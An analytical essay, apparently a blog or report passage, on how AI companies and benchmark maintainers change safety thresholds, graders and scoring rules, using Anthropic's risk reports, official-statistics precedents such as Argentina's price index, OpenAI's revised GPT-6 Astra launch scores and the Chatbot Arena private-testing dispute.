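Meanwhile, the tests behind the threshold have become less useful. Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. The remaining measures give different estimates of how much more capable the unreleased Model 2 was than Mythos 5. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's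 researchers. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Zvi equates to about a month of progress. Whether a limit would have stopped Model 2 might therefore have depended on which score it used.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR, which had access to private data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future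 models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Both statements can be true, as Zinner notes, because the July wording covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. But some duties in the policy are tied to individual models crossing the threshold. For example, Anthropic must get an outside review if a heavily redacted risk report covers such a model. If the company's research as a whole has crossed the threshold but no single model has, the wording leaves it unclear whether that duty applies.

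Some verdicts are available in both old and new versions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's August report raised a February risk rating from very low to low and stated both ratings. When Anthropic planned changes to its February report, METR (2026) updated its own review, kept the original online and listed the differences in an appendix. Readers can therefore see what changed and when, although neither case involved a new scoring rule.

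### Four ways to handle a change of grader

A company with a 5% limit and a better grader has at least four options. It can keep the old grader for existing commitments, or adjust the limit so that it is equally strict under the new one. It can require a pass under both graders. Or it can define the limit by the danger, here a true violation rate of 5%, and work out the corresponding measured rate.

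The table compares these for two chatbots, each tested on 2,000 prompts. One has a true rate of 4% and should pass, and the other has 6% and should fail. The figures are for the graders in the earlier example, and they hold if the replies are independent and the company knows $s$ and $f$ exactly.

| Remedy | Highest true rate that passes, without noise | Chance that the 4% chatbot fails | Chance that the 6% chatbot passes |
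|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader, 5% limit | 5.8% | 0.2% | 41% |
| New grader, limit translated to 5.98% | 5.8% | Under 0.1% | 36% |
| Both graders, 5% limit on each | 4.8% | About 5.4% | At most 1.5% |
| New grader, limit set at 5.2% to match a true 5% | 5.0% | 2.1% | 3.7% |

Keeping the old grader gives everyone what they agreed to, as with the RPI, and almost never fails a safe chatbot. But it passes the unsafe one two times in five. The problem gets worse if a developer trains a model until the old grader catches only half of its violations, because the model can then pass with a true violation rate of 8.2%. The company also has to keep the old grader running, which may be impossible if another firm withdraws the model behind it. Keeping the old grader makes most sense for a commitment that ends soon.

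The translated limit comes from converting the old limit $T$ to a true rate and then to a measured rate under the new grader:

$$T'=f'+(s'-f')\,\frac{T-f}{s-f},$$

where $s'$ and $f'$ describe the new grader. This preserves the strictness of the old rule, including its leniency towards chatbots between 5% and 5.8%. The new grader is less noisy, so it makes slightly fewer mistakes of both kinds. But one translation can't suit every model. A chatbot whose violations the old grader mostly missed could pass before at 8.2%, and now fails at 5.8%. That is an improvement in safety, but the company can no longer describe the change as neutral.

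Requiring a model to pass under both graders cuts the chance of a false pass to 1.5% or less, but raises the chance of a false failure above 5%. In this example, a model that passes under the new grader will usually pass under the old one too, so the company would get almost the same result by using the new grader alone and leaving the limit at 5%. A double test is more useful when nobody yet knows which grader is better, or when the company wants to show that it didn't switch graders to avoid a failure. Re-grading saved replies makes the double test easy to run, but it should be temporary, because each extra test adds false failures. A safe model with a 5% chance of failing each of three independent tests has a 14% chance of failing at least one.

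If the company sets the limit by the true rate, false passes and false failures are both fairly rare. With equal numbers of the two chatbots, the double test is better than this limit if a false pass does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a false failure. For a catastrophic risk, a false pass surely does far more harm than that. The company could then choose a lower limit under the new grader instead, which would be easier to explain than two tests.

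The weakness of this remedy is that the company has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from replies that people have checked. With 400 acceptable replies checked and a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the estimate of $f$ has a standard error of 0.35 points. An error of that size moves the correct limit by almost as much, while the sampling noise in the chatbot's own score is only about 0.5 points. The checkers also have to agree on what counts as a violation.

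For the most serious dangers, there is no true rate to estimate, because nobody can count how often a model helps someone start a pandemic. A company that defines its threshold by such a danger therefore has to describe the danger in words and judge whether a model meets the description, as Anthropic and OpenAI now mostly do. A wrong test score then can't decide the outcome by itself, and a new test doesn't require a new threshold. But nobody can calculate the rate of false passes and false failures, and a company under pressure to release a model can always find a reason to conclude that the model falls below the threshold. The disagreement between METR and Anthropic about the July models shows how much room there is for differing judgements, which is one reason it matters who makes the decision.

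Zvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or its rivals would change the threshold or work around it. He would rather they honoured thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, and he wants them to need a much stronger justification for changing a threshold when a model is about to reach it. GovAI, writing about Anthropic's February rewrite, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. These views are partly compatible, because GovAI's argument supports dropping an unworkable rule early, while Zvi's objection is strongest when the change comes late. A company could satisfy much of both by applying a reworded threshold only to models whose testing starts after the change, and by publishing its verdict on current models under both wordings. This requires no new test runs if only the wording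 changes.

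## Announcing a change and deciding who makes it

When Anthropic rewords one of its safety thresholds, it is changing a rule that it has to follow itself. Governments are in a similar position with official statistics, because they employ the people who measure unemployment and inflation, and voters judge them partly on those figures. Statistical agencies therefore have rules about when to announce a change, how to explain it and who may see the results first. These rules make it harder to time a change for someone's benefit and easier for outsiders to check that nobody has done so, though they don't make the figures more accurate.

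### What the agencies' rules prevent

Before American agencies began setting release dates in advance, a president could choose when to announce their figures. Horrigan (2026), in *How Can We Improve Trust in Federal Economic Statistics?*, notes that President Eisenhower announced favourable unemployment figures just before the elections of 1954, 1956 and 1958. In 1971 President Nixon ordered the Bureau of Labor Statistics to stop its press briefings, after it had interpreted the figures differently from his administration for two months. According to *Statistical Policy Directive 4*, Congress responded with monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the Office of Management and Budget issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3.

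That directive now covers 36 economic indicators, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*, and agencies must publish each one on a date set beforehand. It also restricts early access to the data and requires agencies to announce changes of method publicly. Government officials outside the agency must wait before commenting on a release, so the agency's neutral account comes first. The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics has similar rules on release dates. It also tells agencies to give advance notice of a new method, with reasons, and explain the size and cause of any revision.

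| Rule | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Release dates fixed in advance | Publishing good news before an election or delaying bad news |
| Major changes grouped together, years apart | Changing the method whenever the results disappoint |
| Reasons and expected effects announced first | Finding a reason after seeing who gains |
| Everyone gets the figures at the same time | Trading on early figures or preparing publicity with them |
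| Revised history published with the new figures | Showing only the part of a series that looks good |

Carson and colleagues give examples of good advance notice. Before Australia moved its balance-of-payments figures to a new international standard, its statisticians published sample tables, consulted users, and changed some of their plans in response. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis tells users how much an early estimate is likely to change. In January 2003 it put growth at 0.7% and said that the next two estimates would probably fall between 0.1% and 1.6%. A reader who has seen that range has little reason to distrust a later revision to 1.3%.

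### Argentina's price index

In early 2007, as inflation was rising, Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index. For years afterwards, the official inflation rate was far below those that private economists and some provinces measured. In 2011 the government fined private firms for publishing their own estimates.

The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the official index against prices he collected from supermarket websites between October 2007 and March 2011. His inflation estimates were close to the official rates in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but his estimate for Argentina was nearly three times the official rate. Since the method worked in the other four countries, the use of online prices probably didn't cause the gap in Argentina.

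The IMF censured Argentina in 2013 for its inaccurate data. A new government took office in late 2015, suspended the index, and introduced a replacement in 2016. The IMF then lifted the censure. Argentina's statistical office still warns users to treat its figures for 2007 to 2015 with caution.

### The dismissal of the US labor statistics chief

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of jobs added in May from 144,000 to 19,000, and in June from 147,000 to 14,000. Hours later President Trump fired the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said the numbers were rigged.

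The revisions had an ordinary explanation. The Bureau surveys about 121,000 employers and gives them three months to report. Horrigan says about 60% have replied by the first estimate, just over 90% by the second and 95% by the third. The Bureau also updates its seasonal adjustment every month. The two revisions came to 258,000 jobs, only about 0.16% of all American payroll jobs but large compared with a typical month's growth.

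Horrigan ranks the June revision as the 23rd largest since 1979, or the sixth largest since the Bureau improved its sampling in 2003, although the administration claimed it was the largest since 1968. The commissioner plays no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025), so McEntarfer could hardly have arranged the revision. The Washington Times (2025) reported that William Beach, who ran the Bureau in Trump's first term, called the president's complaints "totally groundless".

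Many people distrusted the official figures in both countries, so distrust alone can't show whether a revision is sound. The order of events is better evidence. Argentina's government replaced the official first, and the figures then moved in its favour. In the United States, a routine process produced figures that embarrassed the government, and the government then dismissed the official. Independent data also contradicted Argentina's index, whereas late survey returns can explain the American revisions.

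Horrigan thinks the Bureau missed a chance to defend its work. Until January 2023, it published a commissioner's statement with each jobs report. It could have used such a statement to explain how much of the revision came from late replies and how much from seasonal adjustment. That probably wouldn't have saved McEntarfer's job, but it would have given journalists a neutral explanation to set beside the president's.

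### Whether open revision costs trust

Horrigan cites a survey in which the share of Americans who agreed that federal statistics are generally accurate fell from 40% to 32% between June and September 2025. During those months people heard about the revisions, the accusation of rigging and the dismissal, so the survey can't show which of them caused the drop.

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to separate the effect of the dismissal from that of the revision. They used an index of economic policy uncertainty that counts newspaper articles on the subject. The index averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week after, an increase of 50%. From how the index had moved after earlier jobs reports, going back to 1985, they estimated that a revision of 258,000 would raise it by only about 8 points, or 7% of the actual increase.

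The dismissal doesn't explain all the rest, because a Federal Reserve governor resigned the same day and trade policy was also in the news. Bloom and colleagues attribute between 22 and 83 points to the dismissal, depending on how they divide the coverage. The index measures newspaper coverage, which isn't quite the same as trust. Still, forty years of jobs reports suggest that large revisions cause little alarm by themselves.

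The closest experiments tested how people react to uncertain figures, not revised ones. In 2020 a team at the University of Cambridge reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Telling people that a figure was uncertain reduced their trust in it only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words rather than numbers. This supports the American practice of publishing a likely range. But readers who accept a range may react differently when the number later changes, especially if the change hurts a politician or company they like.

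Cavallo and two colleagues also studied how Argentine households used the manipulated price index. People roughly corrected for the bias in the official figures, rather than believing or ignoring them, because the bias was well known and fairly steady. Readers of an AI leaderboard would find it much harder to correct for a suspected bias towards one developer, since they would have to guess the size of the bias.

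A direct test would show people the same revision with and without an explanation, and ask how much they trust the publisher. Nobody seems to have done this for official statistics or for AI benchmarks.

### Changing a benchmark around a model launch

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The next day, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index and said it had "deliberately held back updates" during recent major launches. Artificial Analysis did not hold back its change of graders in August, and it released version 4.3 within days of version 4.2.

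Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's Astra in version 4.2, but in version 4.3 Artificial Analysis gave both a score of 53. Astra beat Fable 5.1 on both tests the firm had just added or upgraded. There is no sign that Artificial Analysis chose those tests to help OpenAI. It described the changes as parts of version 5 brought forward, and said that each was justified on its own merits. But outsiders have to rely on the firm's account. It had announced beforehand that more updates would come in the near future, but gave no dates or contents.

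A maintainer that sets the date of a change months ahead can't time the change to suit a result that doesn't exist yet. It could reasonably wait for a lull between major model releases instead, but AI companies now release them so often that there may not be one. The maintainer would also have to decide when the lull had come, and by then it might know which models would gain from the change.

Arena explains its changes well but gives little notice of them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its "Steerability" score used to measure only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. On 30 September 2026 Arena began to judge every turn it could, so getting things right the first time now counts. On 12 October it replaced "Bash Recovery", which measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command,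 with "Bash Reliability", which measures how often commands fail. Many models moved on the leaderboard as a result.

Arena published its reasons for both changes on the day it made them, and said that recalculated past scores would be available soon. A statistical agency would normally have explained the changes beforehand and released the recalculated scores with them. Arena renamed the second score but not Steerability, although both now measure something different.

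An earlier change, on 12 May, came closer to agency practice. Arena had spent two months testing a new way of collecting votes, and it described two biases it had found and corrected. Voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the company that had written the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena also warned that scores might shift slightly over the following month as it added the older votes. Because it added them gradually, a score copied during that month may match neither the old method nor the finished new one.

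ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* briefly lists two scoring changes made in April 2026 to its reasoning games for AI, without estimating their effect. ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, and it raised the maximum score per level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the baseline. Both changes should raise scores, the first because a median player is easier to match.

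### The GPT-6 Astra launch page

OpenAI changed several scores on Astra's launch page after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes for Fortune using saved copies of the page. The table shows the largest changes, along with Astra's mathematics score, which stayed the same.

| Test | Model | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
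|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's internal version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Some changes raised Anthropic's scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, with Fable 5.1 rising from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published page gave 99.99%. In ARC Prize's own tests, Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful harness and only 63% with the standard one, so the choice of harness affected its score far more than the late change did.

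OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so that the page gave its best estimate of how the available models perform. It was considering changing Sol's ExploitBench score back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI had taken the page down for a while that afternoon. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said it couldn't disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

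Fable 5.1's reported score on FrontierMath Tier 4 changed twice in little more than a day. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Two runs of one model could differ by that much because of noise, but noise doesn't explain why somebody replaced the reported result twice. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was 10 points, then 20, then 15. If OpenAI had decided beforehand which run or average to report, and kept to that, readers would have seen one lead.

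The hallucination rates are harder to judge. Both models' rates fell by two to three points and then returned to their original values, which looks more like a change of settings or grading than two separate accidents. Astra's advantage over Sol shrank from 8.0 points to 7.4, but the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's rose from 2.9 to 4.7. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI's technical document for Astra didn't give the number of test items, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the margin of error.

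Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and its settings are still changing. He wants companies that revise a score to state what changed in the test. A dated note below the table of scores would do this, and it would have spared OpenAI some suspicion because readers would have learned of the changes from the company first.

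### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 model to Arena that it had customised to please Arena's voters, and released a different version to the public. In a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena would tighten its own rules.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of favouring a few large companies in its leaderboard, then known as Chatbot Arena. They made four main charges:

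- Private testing: some companies could test many unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.
- Exposure: on some days, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the comparisons, while the highest share for the small company Reka was 3.3%.
- Removal: Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without telling their developers, although its official list of retired models had only 47.
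- Data: companies with more models in more comparisons collected more of the users' questions, which they could train on.

Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena (now Arena), disputes much of this. LMArena said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not 8.8%. The disagreement over that figure is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues attributed 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with only open weights, for a total of 38.6%.

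The harder question is how much a company gains by testing many versions. Suppose $M$ versions are equally good, and each measured rating has a standard error $\sigma$. The best of them will score too high by about

$$c_M\,\sigma,\qquad c_{10}=1.54,\quad c_{27}\approx 2.0,\quad c_{50}=2.25.$$

For a model that faces equal opponents in $n$ votes without ties, $\sigma$ is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ rating points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 identical versions would therefore gain about 13 points by luck after 3,000 votes, and about 22 after 1,000. Arena's own simulation found a gain of 11 points with 50 versions and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 that the formula gives.

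Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their simulation, but their paper gives two figures, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. More versions can't give a smaller gain if everything else stays the same. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, Arena correctly objected that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated versions varied, which Singh and colleagues had chosen.

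"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a real test in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052 on Arena, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is about 1.1 standard errors, so Arena was right to call it noise. But a company that can choose between two noisy results can still publish the higher one.

New votes after release gradually reduce this advantage. If Arena pools $m$ new votes with the $n$ test votes, the bias falls to $n/(n+m)$ of its original size. A 13-point bias from 3,000 test votes would fall to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes. Arena could remove the bias completely by discarding the test votes.

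When a company picks its top-scoring version, it selects for real differences between versions as well as for luck. Arena argues that helping developers find the best version is part of a benchmark's job. However, the winner is the version Arena's voters like best, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on Arena. New votes won't correct that, because they come from the same kind of voters. Willison was disappointed that Arena's reply didn't address the point he found most interesting, that companies could quietly withdraw the versions that scored worse. Publishing those scores would help the public see how reliably a company builds good models.

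Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena's data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena-style questions helps a model with similar questions, but it doesn't show how much the model's rank would improve on the real leaderboard.

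The critics asked Arena to publish every private result, limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time, and list every model it removes. A month later, LMArena (2025) promised a public list of retired models and the full voting data behind the leaderboard. It also promised that if more than 10 versions had been in private testing at once, it would mark scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 new votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), initially gives a preliminary score to any model that went through private testing. The policy no longer specifies how many new votes are enough, and it still lets companies test several versions and withdraw them.

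The 2025 policy also let a developer ask to see its model's rating a day before the public did. American agencies restrict early access to economic data because traders could profit from it. An AI company can also benefit from early access, by preparing its publicity or timing an announcement to overshadow a rival's.

### Maintainers and their funders

Arena also earns money from companies it ranks. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The Next Web (2026) puts annualised sales from Arena's paid evaluation service at about $30 million. This doesn't show that Arena favours its customers, but any change it makes to a formula may change a customer's rank, and readers can't tell whether that affected the decision.

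FrontierMath has a similar problem because its only funder, OpenAI, has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, as Epoch AI states on the results page. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high FrontierMath score for its o3 model. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

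Access could help OpenAI even if it keeps that promise. Its staff can see which kinds of problem its models fail and can report faulty answer keys that rivals cannot spot. If Epoch AI then corrected more errors in the problems OpenAI can see than in the others, OpenAI's models might benefit most.

Epoch AI can test whether OpenAI's access to problems gives its models an advantage by comparing their scores on the problems OpenAI can and can't see. Suppose OpenAI can see half of the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and its model scores 90% on those and 80% on the rest. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the much smaller Tier 4, the standard error would be about 11 points, and chance could easily explain the same gap. The two sets of problems may also differ in difficulty, so Epoch AI should subtract the gap it finds in other companies'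 models.

Disclosure lets readers make allowances, but it doesn't change who decides. American statistical agencies consulted committees of unpaid outside experts until the Trump administration disbanded the committees. A benchmark maintainer could ask a similar group to approve a change before anyone has seen its effect on the ranking. The members would need to have no stake in any of the models, which may be difficult to arrange because so many experts work for AI companies.

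### Notice without giving away the test

Advance notice is riskier for a benchmark than for a price index, because an AI company can train its models for an upcoming test, whereas shops don't change their prices in response to a new formula. If a new test has a 10% weight in an index and a company uses the notice period to raise its model's test score by 15 points, the model's index score rises by 1.5 points, more than enough to break the tie between Fable 5.1 and Astra.

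Some of that gain may be real. If a company hears that office work will count for more and makes its model better at spreadsheets, customers benefit. The harm comes when the model learns the particular test, which is much easier if the tasks are public.

Artificial Analysis shows how much a maintainer can publish while keeping tasks private. For its office-project test AA-Briefcase, it gives the number of tasks (91), the weight, the harness, the prompts, the limit of 500 turns and the grading models, and it offers a separate set of sample tasks. For AutomationBench-AA it names the six business areas covered by 657 private tasks. Most of this could appear before a change takes effect:

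| Detail | When to announce it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Date, reason and parts affected | In advance | Very small |
| Weights, number of tasks and broad subjects | In advance | Companies concentrate on the heaviest tests |
| Harness, tools and limits | In advance | Companies adjust their models to the harness |
| Effect on models already released | In advance, as a range | Test runs send private tasks to the developers' computers |
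| Names of the grading models | With the first results | Companies train models to please those graders |
| Private tasks and answers | After retirement | The test stops measuring anything new |

A short notice period gives users time to save old scores while leaving companies less time to train. Companies can still do some tuning, since they can change their prompts and settings in an afternoon. Every developer should get the notice at the same time, because a day's warning for one company distorts a ranking more than a week's warning for everyone.

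A maintainer can also commit to a private test without revealing it. Before testing any model, the maintainer publishes a hash of the complete set of tasks, answers and grading code. When it retires the tasks, it releases the files, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. Outsiders then know that the maintainer didn't swap a task or alter an answer after seeing the scores. They still can't tell whether it tried several versions of the test privately before choosing which hash to publish, so the commitment is most convincing if it comes before the release of the models that the test will rank.
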